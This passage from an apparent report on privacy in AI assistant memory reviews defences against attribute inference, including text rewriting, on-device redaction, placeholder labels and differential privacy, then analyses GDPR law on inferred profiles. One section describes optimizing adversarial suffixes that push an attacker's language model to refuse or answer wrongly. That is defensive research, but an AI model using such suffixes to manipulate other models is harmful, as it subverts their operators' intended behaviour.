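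Both loops removed much more than a commercial tool that masks names and places. After that tool was applied, GPT-4, an earlier attacker, was still 56% accurate on the first set and 62% on the second. TRACE clearly outperformed the earlier loop only on SynthPAI, and it changed the text more. A model judge that rated meaning, readability and invented content gave TRACE 86.7 out of 100 in one comparison and 80.8 in another, while the earlier loop scored 88.3 and 91.7. In the formula, TRACE lowers L but also lowers U somewhat.

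With a small Llama model as the attacker, TRACE cut the attacker's accuracy from 74% to 7% on location and from 79% to 53% on gender. If about half the writers are women, 53% is hardly better than guessing, and the gender leakage is close to zero. Yan and colleagues instead see the gender result as a limit of rewriting, because an attacker can still collect an answer for every user.

### Making the attacker's model refuse

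Yan and colleagues also tried to make the attacker's model refuse to guess. Their software adds a short string to the end of the user's writing without changing the user's own words. It then swaps parts of the string at random and keeps the changes that make a refusal more likely. It first looks for a string that makes the model begin its reply with "I", then for one that makes the next word "cannot" or "apologize".

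Together with TRACE, this brought accuracy below 5% on four open models. The search requires the probabilities that a model assigns to its next words, so Yan and colleagues could not apply it to GPT-4o or Gemini. If an attacker guesses at random whenever the model refuses, accuracy rises to about 13% to 16%. One open model, Qwen2.5, tended to keep guessing after a refusal, so Yan and colleagues instead searched for strings that led it to a wrong answer.

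A string optimized on three Llama models also worked on two others not used in the optimization, so the defender does not need to know which model the attacker has. But an attacker who notices an odd string at the end of a post can delete it. The method suits public posts better than chats, because a user who sends a message to an assistant wants the model to answer.

### Asking the question without the person in it

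Dash and colleagues designed Attribution Shield, a tool that predicts what ChatGPT would save to memory from a message, warns the user if that memory would be sensitive, and suggests another wording. For example, it is meant to turn "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?"

The system uses open models with 20 to 32 billion parameters, which were either trained on about 87 examples from five users or shown ten examples with each request. Predicting a memory took less than half a second.

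The reported headline result is that over 94% of the rewrites prevented attribution to the user. This figure comes from about 36 messages. GPT-4o compared each original with its rewrite and chose the one that attributed less to the user's personal actions. It chose the trained model's rewrite in 94.4% of cases, which would be 34 out of 36, and the other version's rewrite every time. Two of the researchers mostly agreed with these choices.

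A rewrite can win this comparison and still reveal a lot about the user. Someone who asks how to quit cannabis is more likely than the average person to use it, and the provider knows which account the question came from. The 94% doesn't measure L, because nobody tried to infer the user's attributes from the rewrites, as Yan and colleagues did in their tests.

The rewrites appear to reduce usefulness only modestly. The researchers judged that 87% to 91% of them still led to a useful answer. But the tool can remove too much. When one woman described her weight, symptoms and blood test result, the trained model reduced this to a general question about determining whether the user could have diabetes, so the assistant would have no test result to interpret.

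Liu and colleagues address this problem with a tool that runs a small model on the user's device. The model keeps, removes or replaces each sensitive statement, depending on the purpose of the request. It sends the edited request to the remote assistant, then adds the withheld details back into the reply. Users can choose a mode that favours either usefulness or privacy.

In the useful mode, 86.8% of answers to 200 test requests were at least as good as answers to the originals. In the private mode, 40.5% of the sensitive statements still reached the remote assistant. The main reason was that the small model found only 72.7% of them. It then chose to keep 17.9% of those it had found:

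0.273 + (0.727 × 0.179) ≈ 0.40

Better choices about what to keep could therefore remove at most about a third of the remaining leak. The rest comes from statements the tool failed to detect, and most users who tried to judge messages themselves failed for the same reason. DeepSeek-V4-Flash produced both the scores and the tool's training examples, so the scores may be biased in favour of the tool's choices.

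### Keeping private details out of the cloud

An assistant with memory has to recognize the same person or place months later, so a tool that edits single requests isn't enough. *MemPrivacy* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes software that replaces private details with consistent labels.

Suppose a user writes, "Email my test results to Dr. Novak at the Elm Street clinic." A small model on the phone finds the private details and replaces the doctor's name with a label such as NAME_1 and the clinic with ADDRESS_1. The provider receives and stores only the labelled text. The phone keeps the list that links labels to details and uses it to put the real details back into any reply. If the user mentions Dr. Novak again later, the phone uses the same label.

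The software sorts information into four levels:

- Level 1 covers general preferences, habits and tastes, which stay readable.
- Level 2 covers details that identify someone, such as names, addresses and account names.
- Level 3 covers information that could do serious harm, including medical and financial records and religious belief.
- Level 4 covers passwords, keys and other secrets that a thief could use at once.

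Users can choose which of the upper three levels to hide. In the main test, the software hid all three levels. Three existing memory programs then answered 615 questions about fictional users, using GPT-4.1 to run the memory and write the answers.

| Memory program | No protection | Labels that show the type | Labels without a type | Details erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangMem | 65.4% | 64.1% | 58.7% | 38.7% |
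| Mem0 | 68.6% | 67.9% | 63.9% | 26.8% |
| Memobase | 38.6% | 37.9% | 33.9% | 21.6% |

The typed labels lowered performance by about one percentage point, and by no more than 1.6 points when Chen and colleagues repeated the test on conversations from *PERSONAMEM-V2*. Erasing the details lowered it by 17 to 42 points in the main test. The label ADDRESS_1 indicates that the hidden detail is a place, so a model can use it to answer a question about where the clinic is without receiving the address.

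Labels work less well when the assistant has to reason from the hidden fact. If CONDITION_1 replaces "gout", the provider's model can still remind the user of an appointment about it, but has no basis for leaving beer off a menu. The losses in the table may be small partly because many of the questions test recall of a detail rather than reasoning from it.

Chen and colleagues define leakage as the chance that an attacker recovers any private detail, but their privacy experiments measure only how well the small model finds and classifies such details. The best version of the model scored 86% on their own dense test conversations and 94% on the more ordinary ones from *PERSONAMEM-V2*. Any detail it misses goes to the provider as plain text.

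Even perfect detection would leave the level 1 preferences readable. The provider could still infer the user's diet, and perhaps their religion, from requests such as the one for a lentil curry. MemPrivacy protects well against a thief who wants names and passwords, but much less against someone who infers attributes from habits.

### Selecting memories by task

Other defences let the provider keep its full memory but limit what the assistant does with it. One is the instruction not to state or presuppose personal attributes, which worked best for Kaneko and colleagues. Another is to give the model only the memories a task requires, so that when a user requests a formal letter, it receives their address but not the fact that they have diabetes.

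This works for facts unrelated to the task, but not for sensitive facts that the task requires. *DP-MemView* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes an outside meal-planning app that questions a user's assistant. The app can't read the assistant's memory or ask about diabetes directly. But if it asks for breakfast, lunch and snack suggestions over several weeks and they are all low in sugar, it can work out the diagnosis. Each reply reveals little and uses the diabetes for a legitimate purpose.

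To measure this kind of leak, Kim and colleagues created 320 pairs of memories. The memories in each pair differed only in four to six entries, which suggested diabetes, pregnancy, debt or a recent job loss in one and were neutral in the other. The assistant answered the same questions with each memory, and a classifier tried to tell which memory the assistant had used for a series of 16 replies.

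When a small Qwen model received the full text of the relevant memories, the classifier's AUC was 0.84, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Selecting memories by task lowered the AUC only to 0.83. Deleting sensitive words from the finished replies lowered it to 0.79, which fits Huang and colleagues' finding that a reply can reveal diabetes without using the word.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn from a whole series of replies. It compares two memories, M and M′, that differ only in the protected information. A system is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible outputs O,

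Pr[output in O | M] ≤ e^ε × Pr[output in O | M′] + δ

Epsilon (ε) limits how much the two memories may differ in how often they produce any given output. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for outputs that break this limit. When ε and δ are both zero, the two memories produce every output equally often, so the replies reveal nothing about the protected information. DP-MemView sets δ to zero.

With δ = 0, seeing an output can multiply the odds of a suspicion by at most e^ε. Suppose an app's owner thinks there is a 10% chance that a user has diabetes, which is odds of 1 to 9. At ε = 1, the replies can raise those odds to at most:

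(1/9) × e¹ ≈ 0.30, which is a probability of 0.30 / 1.30 ≈ 23%

The limit holds however clever the attacker is. It also works in the other direction, so the suspicion can't fall below about 4%.

The values of ε add up over repeated uses. A single use at ε = 0.1 multiplies the odds by at most 1.105 and can raise the suspicion only to 10.9%. Ten such uses can multiply the odds by e¹, as a single use at ε = 1 can, and raise the suspicion to 23%. The limit on total ε is therefore called a privacy budget. An assistant can use it on one revealing reply or on many vague ones, but must stop when it runs out.

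### How DP-MemView spends the budget

DP-MemView uses a program to read the memory and choose one instruction from a fixed list, such as "give advice that takes blood sugar into account" or "answer in general terms". The model that writes the reply receives only that instruction. The list is the same for everyone, so the presence of an instruction on it reveals nothing about a particular user.

The program gives each instruction v a score u(v) between 0 and 1 for how well it suits the question and the memory. It then makes a weighted random choice:

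chance of choosing v ∝ exp(ε × u(v) / 2Δ)

Here Δ is the most that a score can change when the protected memories change, which was 0.6 in the experiments. Suppose ε is 0.67 and there are only two instructions. The general one scores 0.5 for every user, while the blood-sugar one scores 0.9 for a user with diabetes and 0.3 for a user without. The program then chooses the blood-sugar instruction 56% of the time for the user with diabetes and 47% of the time for the other user.

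An app that sees the resulting advice learns very little, because people without diabetes receive the same advice almost as often. But the user with diabetes also fails to receive it 44% of the time. Always choosing the instruction with the higher score would serve that user better, but it would also reveal the diabetes. When Kim and colleagues tried this, the AUC rose from 0.49 to 0.75.

The program keeps a separate budget for each protected attribute. An entry about cheap meals for a special diet may suggest both debt and diabetes, so reading it uses some of both budgets. When a budget has too little left for another choice, the program uses the general instruction instead. In the main tests, each attribute had a budget of 2, enough for three choices at about 0.67 each.

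| What the model received | Attacker's AUC | Suitable personalization | Unsuitable personalization | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General instruction only | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| Text of the relevant memories | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.78 |
| Memories selected by task | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.77 |
| Labels in place of protected memories | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.85 |
| DP-MemView | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

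Claude Sonnet 4.6 assigned the scores in the last three columns, which range from 0 to 1. Blood-sugar advice, for example, is suitable personalization if the user's memory points to diabetes and unsuitable if it doesn't.

DP-MemView hid the attributes about as well as a system without memory and scored almost as high on suitable personalization as one with the full text. However, compared with the general instruction, it increased unsuitable personalization nearly as much as suitable personalization, so part of the gain may come from giving everyone more specific advice. Some unsuitable personalization is unavoidable, since replies that fit only people with diabetes would identify them.

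The row for labels shows results for an adaptation of MemPrivacy that replaced every protected memory with a label and never restored the details. Personalization was lower than with no memory, which supports the concern that labels fail when the assistant has to reason from a hidden fact.

Results were similar for small Llama and Gemma models and for memories adapted from public texts, where the AUC for DP-MemView was at most 0.56. All three models had only 7 to 9 billion weights. Giving the models the full text of the memories lowered the overall quality of their answers, perhaps because small models are easily distracted. A frontier model might make better use of that text, so withholding it could hurt the answers more.

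### What the guarantee leaves out

A budget of 2 is a weak promise. It allows a 10% suspicion to rise to 45%. Kim and colleagues also tried other budgets with the Qwen model:

| Budget | Highest level a 10% suspicion can reach | Attacker's AUC | Suitable personalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 45% | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 86% | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 8 | 99.7% | 0.61 | 0.53 |

The classifier inferred far less than the guarantee allowed, even with a budget of 8. A better attacker might infer more, up to the bound in the second column. In this test, strengthening the guarantee by lowering the budget from 4 to 1 hardly reduced personalization.

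The guarantee covers only the memories on each attribute's list. Someone has to decide in advance that entries about insulin, hypoglycaemia and a glucose monitor all point to diabetes. If the list leaves out a standing order for sugar-free sweets, the replies can reveal the diabetes through that entry without drawing on the privacy budget. The guarantee therefore depends on first finding the hidden cues, which people and software both do imperfectly.

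The program also has to choose which entries to read without looking at their contents. Ordinary retrieval chooses entries by their contents, so a provider would have to change how most existing memory systems search in order to add DP-MemView. Other side channels also matter, since the AUC rose to 0.98 when the attacker could see the program's highest score.

The design doesn't protect against the provider, or against a thief or a court that obtains the memory itself. The guarantee also doesn't cover what users type, so a user who tells the meal-planning app about the diabetes reveals it without using any of the budget.

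A privacy budget meant to last a lifetime would run out. In the main tests, after three personalized choices, the program treated the user like anybody else in matters related to the protected attribute. A user who wants help with diabetes for ten years would need a very large budget, very vague advice or a budget that refills, and each refill lets the app infer more about the user. Differential privacy suits occasional contact with an outside app better than long-term use of an assistant that the user trusts.

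### Personal without being intrusive

A reply can also use a fact without stating it. An assistant with records of a user's late shifts can suggest a restaurant open at eleven, or it can add that the user has left work after ten on 14 of the past 20 weekdays. Both replies use the same records, but the second is much more likely to disturb the user.

Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on this difference in *LUNAR*. They created 150 fictional users, each with 12 weeks of app records about clothing, food, housing and travel, and had the models answer 300 requests with the full records in view. GPT-5.1 then scored each reply from 1 to 5 on personalization and, separately, on privacy. The privacy score fell if a reply summarized the user's habits at length, brought in unrelated data, cited exact times and places, or drew conclusions about the user's personality or values.

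Models that personalized more tended to score worse on privacy. But of the ten models that averaged above 3 for personalization, six also averaged above 3 for privacy. These six included Kimi-K2.6, which had the second-highest personalization score (3.83). The other four included Gemini Flash, which had the highest (3.90), and DeepSeek-V4-Flash (3.57). Models with similar personalization scores can therefore differ widely on privacy, and a provider that chooses a model by its personalization score alone may get one that does worse on privacy.

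These privacy scores measure how intrusive a reply seems to a model, not what a reader could infer from it. A reply that suggests low-sugar meals every day without mentioning diabetes would score well and still reveal the condition to the meal-planning app. When three people rated 40 of the replies, their privacy rankings agreed with GPT-5.1's 71.1% of the time, so a difference of a few tenths of a point between two models may mean little.

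The scoring may also create part of the trade-off. The same judge scored replies higher on one scale for covering the relevant facts about a user and lower on another for displaying those facts too openly. A model that mentions many details would do better on the first scale and worse on the second, even if users didn't mind. Zhang and colleagues chose 3 as the dividing line on both scales because it is the midpoint, and a different line would change the "six of ten" result.

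Their other results show that personalization improved for all 19 models when they received only the records relevant to a request, with scores rising from 3.83 to 4.07 for Kimi-K2.6 and from 2.42 to 3.12 for Qwen3-32B. However, the researchers knew in advance which records were relevant, and a real system would have to work that out. Kimi-K2.6's score fell to 3.15 with ordinary retrieval and to 2.97 with Mem0's condensed notes.

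Keeping records from different parts of a person's life apart also made personalization worse. For requests that needed records from several areas, such as food and travel, the researchers gave seven models records from only one. Scores fell by 0.39 for the weakest model and 1.03 for Kimi-K2.6. Users who want their assistant to keep work, health and family separate would lose the most with the models that are best at combining them.

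## What European data protection law requires of inferred profiles

Most of these defences are voluntary, but in Europe providers must also follow the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It covers companies based elsewhere if they offer services to people in the European Union. Regulators can fine a company that breaks the rules discussed here up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

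Suppose a user asks an assistant for low-sugar breakfasts, then asks how to keep medicine cool on a flight, and later asks whether a blood sugar reading is high, without explaining why. The assistant's software saves the note "probably has diabetes" to its memory. The user is actually looking after her father, who has the disease.

### Personal data, even if wrong

Article 4(1) of the GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person. The provider stores the inferred profile under the user's account, so it can easily tell whom the profile describes. The definition does not require the information to be true.

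The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, interpreted the definition of personal data broadly in *Nowak* (C-434/16, 2017). Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, had failed an exam and wanted to see his script. The Court held that his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data. Opinions and assessments count if they are linked to a person by their content, purpose or effect. The diabetes note meets all three tests, since it describes the user's health, exists to adapt answers to her, and changes what she sees.

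A provider could cite an older case, *YS and Others* (C-141/12, 2014), to argue that its inferences are analysis and therefore not personal data. In that case, people who had applied for Dutch residence permits asked for the legal analysis in their files. The Court held that the facts about each applicant were personal data but the analysis was not. The examiner's comments are a closer comparison, however, because the diabetes note is a new factual claim about a person, whereas the Dutch officials were applying the law to known facts.

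If personal data means any information relating to an identifiable person, studies of assistant memory probably undercount it. Dash and colleagues classified 28% of ChatGPT's notes as containing personal data, and 91% of participants had at least one such note. But a note that an account holder prefers short replies also relates to an identifiable person, so almost every note in a personal account should count, including those that reveal nothing sensitive.

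### When a note amounts to profiling

Article 4(4) of the GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as health, personal preferences, interests and behaviour. Software profiles a user when it infers from three requests that she probably has diabetes, and also when it infers that she likes short answers.

Saving a fact at the user's request is different, because software that copies "remember that I'm vegetarian" into memory has not evaluated anything. The distinction matters for ChatGPT, which wrote most of its early notes without a detected request.

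The law allows profiling, but the provider needs a legal basis for it and must tell users about it. The provider may also have to assess the risks in writing before it starts, as Article 35 of the GDPR requires for large-scale processing of health data.

### Legal basis and purpose

Article 6 lists six legal bases for processing personal data. Three of them could plausibly support an assistant's memory: consent, a contract with the user, and the provider's legitimate interests.

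A provider that relies on the contract must show that it needs the memory to deliver what it promised. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21, 2023), a dispute over Facebook combining data from different services and websites, the Court held that the processing must be objectively indispensable to a central part of the service. The Court doubted that a social network needs to personalize content, because it could offer an equivalent service without doing so. The same reasoning seems to apply to assistants that let users turn memory off and keep chatting. A company that sold memory as its main product would have a better argument.

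To rely on legitimate interests, a provider must have a lawful interest, such as improving its answers, and must need the data for that interest, and the user's interests and rights must not outweigh it. The last condition depends partly on what users can reasonably expect. The participants in *Beyond PII* could barely predict what a model would infer, which makes it hard to argue that users expect a particular inference about their health, though they may well expect the assistant to remember that they like short answers.

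Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. A provider can ask for consent to use one kind of information for one purpose, even though it can't list every future inference at sign-up. A user who agrees that the assistant may "remember health information to suggest suitable meals" knows roughly what she has accepted.

Whatever the legal basis, Article 5 restricts what the provider does next:

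- Purpose limitation: the provider must state its purposes and may not reuse the data for an incompatible one. If it recorded the diabetes to suggest breakfasts, it could not simply give the note to an insurer.
- Data minimization: the provider may keep only what it needs. "Wants low-sugar breakfasts" would usually be enough to answer the user's requests.
- Storage limitation: the provider may not keep the note in identifiable form for longer than its purpose requires.
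- Accuracy: the provider must take reasonable steps to correct or erase inaccurate data.

In *Schrems v Meta* (C-446/21, 2024), the Court held that data minimization bars a social network from using all the personal data it has gathered to target advertising without limits on time or type of data. The case concerned advertising, but the principle also applies to an assistant's memory that grows for years.

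The accuracy rule applies to inferences as well as facts that users supply. Loomba and Leong give the example of someone with a gluten allergy who asks for a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake. If the software concludes that the user is no longer allergic and saves that conclusion, it creates an accuracy problem under Article 5. The diabetes note is the same kind of error, because it treats a request for someone else as evidence about the user.

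### Health data that nobody disclosed

Article 9 prohibits processing special category data, such as data about health, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation or ethnic origin, unless an exception applies. Contract and legitimate interests are not among the exceptions, so the provider of a commercial assistant would normally need the user's explicit consent to process such data. The special categories leave out some information that people commonly consider sensitive, such as income and debt, so only the ordinary rules apply to a note that a user is probably in financial trouble.

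The user has never mentioned an illness of her own, but the Court has ruled three times that indirect information can count:

- *OT* (C-184/20, 2022) concerned a Lithuanian law under which an authority published the private interests of people in public roles, including the names of their partners. The Court held that a partner's name is special category data if readers can deduce someone's sexual orientation from it.
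- In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt*, it held that data about visits to certain websites and apps can reveal protected information. It does not matter whether the information is correct, or whether the company was trying to obtain it.
- *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23, 2024) concerned a pharmacist who sold medicines through Amazon. The Court treated customers' orders as health data even though the medicines needed no prescription and the customers might have been buying them for somebody else.

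Together, these cases make it hard to argue that "probably has diabetes" is not health data. Article 9 still applies to the note despite the word "probably" and the mistake about the father.

The legal position is less clear before anyone writes the note. A request for low-sugar breakfasts slightly raises the chance that the user has diabetes, much as the food requests in the lentil curry example raised the chance that the user followed a certain religion. If every message that changes the odds counts as special category data, Article 9 covers most of what people type. Daniel Solove, an American law professor, argues more radically in *Data Is What Data Does* (2024) that inference makes the line between sensitive and ordinary data unworkable, and that the law should regulate harm and risk instead.

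The Court has not said how probable an inference must be for Article 9 to apply. The stored note is more clearly covered, because the provider's software has already inferred the illness and can act on it. Recording only the food preference would reduce the data but might still fall under Article 9, since a reader could deduce the illness from enough records of low-sugar breakfasts. The Court also held in the Meta case that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the prohibition covers the whole set.

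By default, Claude doesn't save health information unless the user turns this on after a notice. This resembles a request for explicit consent, so it fits these rules better than silent storage does. A regulator or court would have to decide whether the wording of a particular notice is specific enough.

### What the user can demand

Several rights follow from the fact that the note is personal data. The provider must normally respond within a month.

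| Right | What the user can ask for | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Access (Article 15) | A copy of the note, its purpose, who received it and what is known about its source | The copy must not harm other people's rights |
| Correction (Article 16) | A corrected note, or an added statement | A probability can be accurate even if she is healthy |
| Erasure (Article 17) | Deletion, for example if she withdraws consent or the processing was unlawful | Exceptions include legal claims |
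| Portability (Article 20) | The messages she typed, in a form other software can read | Does not cover inferences, according to regulators' guidelines |
| Objection (Article 21) | An end to profiling that relies on legitimate interests | The provider may continue if it shows compelling grounds; the right does not cover processing that relies on consent or a contract |

A settings page may not satisfy the right of access. In *F.F. v Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde* (C-487/21, 2023), the Court defined a copy as a faithful and intelligible reproduction of all the data. The memory that assistants show is often incomplete, but users can formally request the rest, including inferences that no page displays.

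An inference is harder to correct than an address. In *Nowak*, the Court observed that a candidate can't use data protection law to correct wrong exam answers, because the script accurately records what he wrote. He could complain if the examiners had mixed up his script with someone else's. The user's case is closer to the mix-up, because the software attributed her father's illness to her.

But the provider might reply that the note is qualified with "probably", and that most people who send such messages do have diabetes. European regulators discussed a similar case in their guidelines on profiling, revised in 2018, in which a surgery's computer puts a patient in a group at high risk of heart disease and the patient never develops it. Under the guidelines, the classification could still be accurate because it describes a risk rather than an illness, but the patient can add a statement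 with more information. The user could correct the mistake by stating that she cares for her father, though she would have to disclose his illness.

Even if a provider erases an inference, its software may draw the same conclusion again from old chats, as with deletion in commercial assistants. After a successful objection, the provider must stop the profiling as well as delete its result. If the provider relies on consent, withdrawing that consent should also stop future processing.

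The father has rights too, but little chance to use them. Suppose the software had correctly recorded that the user's father has diabetes. If he is identifiable, the note is health data about him, and his daughter can't give explicit consent on his behalf by typing a question. The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity, which may cover her, but not the company that provides the assistant. Article 14 would normally require the provider to inform him, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Even if that exception applies, the provider still needs a separate exception under Article 9 to store his health data, and it is hard to see which one would fit.

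### Breakfasts, loans and jobs

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing, including profiling, and that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention.

Most personalized answers fall outside this rule. If an assistant suggests porridge because it has wrongly inferred that the user has diabetes, she may be annoyed, but she loses no legal right or important opportunity. The rule would apply if an employer's software rejected her job application because of the same inference.

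A company can't always avoid Article 22 by leaving the final decision to somebody else. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks. It argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, made the lending decision. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, 2023), the Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused loans to people with poor scores.

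The same reasoning could apply to an assistant. If a provider sold an insurer a list of users who probably have diabetes, and the insurer rejected nearly all of them, the provider could be making automated decisions itself. If the insurer treated the list as a minor factor, Article 22 might not apply, though selling health data would still conflict with Article 9.

When Article 22 does apply, the law allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result. Basing such a decision on health data also requires either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

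People can also ask how an automated decision about them was made. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), a phone company had refused someone a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that the company responsible for the check must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied in a form the person can understand, and that sending a complex formula is not enough. It may help to explain how different data would have changed the result, for example that the applicant would have passed without one unpaid bill. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, a regulator or court must weigh that claim against the person's right to an explanation.

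Language models make this duty difficult to meet, because a model's own explanation of the diabetes inference may not be the real reason for it. A provider could instead remove each message in turn and test whether the model still makes the inference. If deleting the question about the blood sugar reading changes the result, the provider has evidence that the question contributed to the inference. The right to an explanation mainly concerns decisions covered by Article 22, so a user who only received unsuitable breakfast suggestions would probably have a right only to access the note and information about its source.

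### When chat logs count as anonymous

None of these duties apply to anonymous information. Under Recital 26, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the GDPR, a person is identifiable if someone could single them out by means reasonably likely to be used. Whether a means is reasonably likely to be used depends on factors such as its cost, the time needed and the technology available.

Replacing a name with a code is usually pseudonymization, which makes identification harder but still possible for anyone who has the key linking codes to names. The EU Court of Justice addressed this in *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P, 2025). After the Spanish bank Banco Popular collapsed, the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency, collected comments from shareholders and creditors. It sent some of them to the accounting firm Deloitte with codes in place of names and kept the key.

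The comments remained personal data for the agency. Whether they were personal data for Deloitte depended on whether it could realistically identify the writers. The Court also held that the agency's duty to tell people about recipients had to be judged from the agency's point of view when it collected the comments, so it could not avoid that duty by arguing that Deloitte would not know who had written them. The case arose under the separate data protection rules for EU institutions, but the definition of personal data is the same.

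A provider that removes account names from chat logs before sending the logs to a research company can still link them to accounts, so the GDPR continues to apply to its own copy. Whether it applies to the research company depends partly on what the chats contain. Learning from redacted logs that a writer is Brazilian does not identify that person, but learning the names of a small employer, a rare illness and a village might.

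The outcome of this test also changes with technology. In *Breyer* (C-582/14, 2016), the Court accepted that a means of identification may be unrealistic if it takes a disproportionate amount of time, money and labour. Lermen and colleagues' software cost a few dollars per person and worked without an investigator. An unchanged log that was anonymous in 2020 may therefore be personal data in 2026.

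AI models need a separate analysis. Under Opinion 28/2024 of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data from the model, or obtaining it through ordinary questions, is insignificant. Regulators have to check this case by case. The opinion offers little help with stored memory, which Loomba and Leong compare to a conventional database rather than the opaque contents of a trained model. A provider can search for the diabetes note and delete it without retraining the model.

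### Should companies have to justify their inferences?

Oxford researchers Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that these protections were too weak. They called inferences "economy class" personal data because people could often see and correct what they had supplied but had much less control over what a company concluded from it. In their reading of *YS* and *Nowak*, the Court left the quality of assessments and decisions largely to other areas of law.

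Their proposal covers "high-risk" inferences. These damage privacy or reputation, or are hard to verify and affect important decisions. Before using one, a company would have to show:

1. why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference;
2. why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the intended use; and
3. that the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable.

People could then challenge an unreasonable inference. In the diabetes example, the provider would have to explain why it is acceptable to draw a conclusion about someone's health from questions about food and medicine, and why it needs that conclusion to suggest breakfasts. It would also have to know how often such notes are wrong.

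Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of users have diabetes. The software flags 80% of them and 5% of everyone else. The share of flagged users who have the disease is:

(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.64

More than a third of the notes would be false. That error rate might be tolerable for recipes but not for insurance, and the user can't discover it by reading her own note.

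One reply is that existing law already provides much of this protection. Dara Hallinan and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in *Opinions Can Be Incorrect (In Our Opinion)!* (2020) that the accuracy principle applies to opinions about people as well as facts. The Court has since strengthened the position of people with inferred profiles. It applied Article 9 to deductions in *OT* and *Lindenapotheke*, broadened the meaning of an automated decision in *SCHUFA*, and clarified what the right to an explanation requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

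The right also faces practical objections. To measure the error rate of its diabetes inferences, the provider would need to know which users have diabetes, so it might have to collect more health data to justify the inferences. It could use paid volunteers instead, but they might not resemble its other users. Companies would resist publishing details of their methods, and Wachter and Mittelstadt acknowledge that trade secrets and intellectual property would limit the right.

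The later cases weaken the claim that inferences have second-class status, especially for health and credit, but they do not create a general duty to justify an inference to the person it concerns before using it. A company must be able to show a regulator that it follows the GDPR, and may have to assess the risks in advance, but it normally does not have to give users evidence that its inferences are reliable. Protection is weakest for inferences outside Article 9 that never lead to a formal decision, such as a note that someone is lonely or bad with money.

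### What regulators have decided

European regulators do not appear to have issued a decision or guideline specifically on assistant memory. Their profiling guidelines predate today's assistants, and Opinion 28/2024 expressly excludes special category data and automated decisions.

The closest decision came in 2025, when Italy's privacy regulator fined Luka, the company behind the companion app Replika, €5 million after finding that it had not properly identified a legal basis for its processing and had no effective age checks. Replika stores what users tell it, but the decision does not establish when storing such information is lawful. Providers therefore have to apply general rules and court cases about exams, pharmacies and credit scores to this kind of memory.

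### The Digital Omnibus in December 2026

The EU is considering changes to several of these rules. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament must still settle its own position before the two negotiate with the Commission's help. The existing GDPR applies until they adopt a final text.

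Parliament may take some time to decide on the Digital Omnibus package. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reported that it expected to decide in February 2027. *Ranking* (2026), by the privacy campaign group noyb, covers more than 1,000 amendments from members of Parliament to the privacy parts of the package. In early December, *Digital Omnibus*, by the Swedish employers' confederation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that negotiations in Parliament had paused because of disagreements within its largest group, the European People's Party.

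Four of the proposed changes matter for inferred profiles, and one of them concerns the definition of personal data. The Commission wanted information to fall outside the GDPR for any company that could not realistically identify the person, even if another company could. The Council decided to keep the existing definition and add rules on pseudonymization (White, 2026, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The Commission's version would have made little difference to the diabetes note, because the provider knows whose account the note belongs to, but it could have mattered for logs sent to other companies.

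A new Article 88bis would let companies process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interests, without asking for consent, as KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains. Since it covers operation as well as training, the article could also help a provider justify an assistant's memory. The member states rejected the idea in a compromise text from April, as Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported, but they later changed their minds.

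The campaign group noyb opposes the article. In its *AI: EU Member States approve "digital expropriation" for AI companies* (2026), Schrems argues that AI companies' profits would "typically trump" the right to privacy. The group points out that the safeguards named in the article, including the right to object, already exist. But its claim that processing would become automatically lawful may go too far. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), an earlier draft dated 22 June, kept the rule that a person's interests and rights can override the company's. The effect would depend largely on whether regulators and courts still applied that test rigorously once the law named AI as a legitimate interest.

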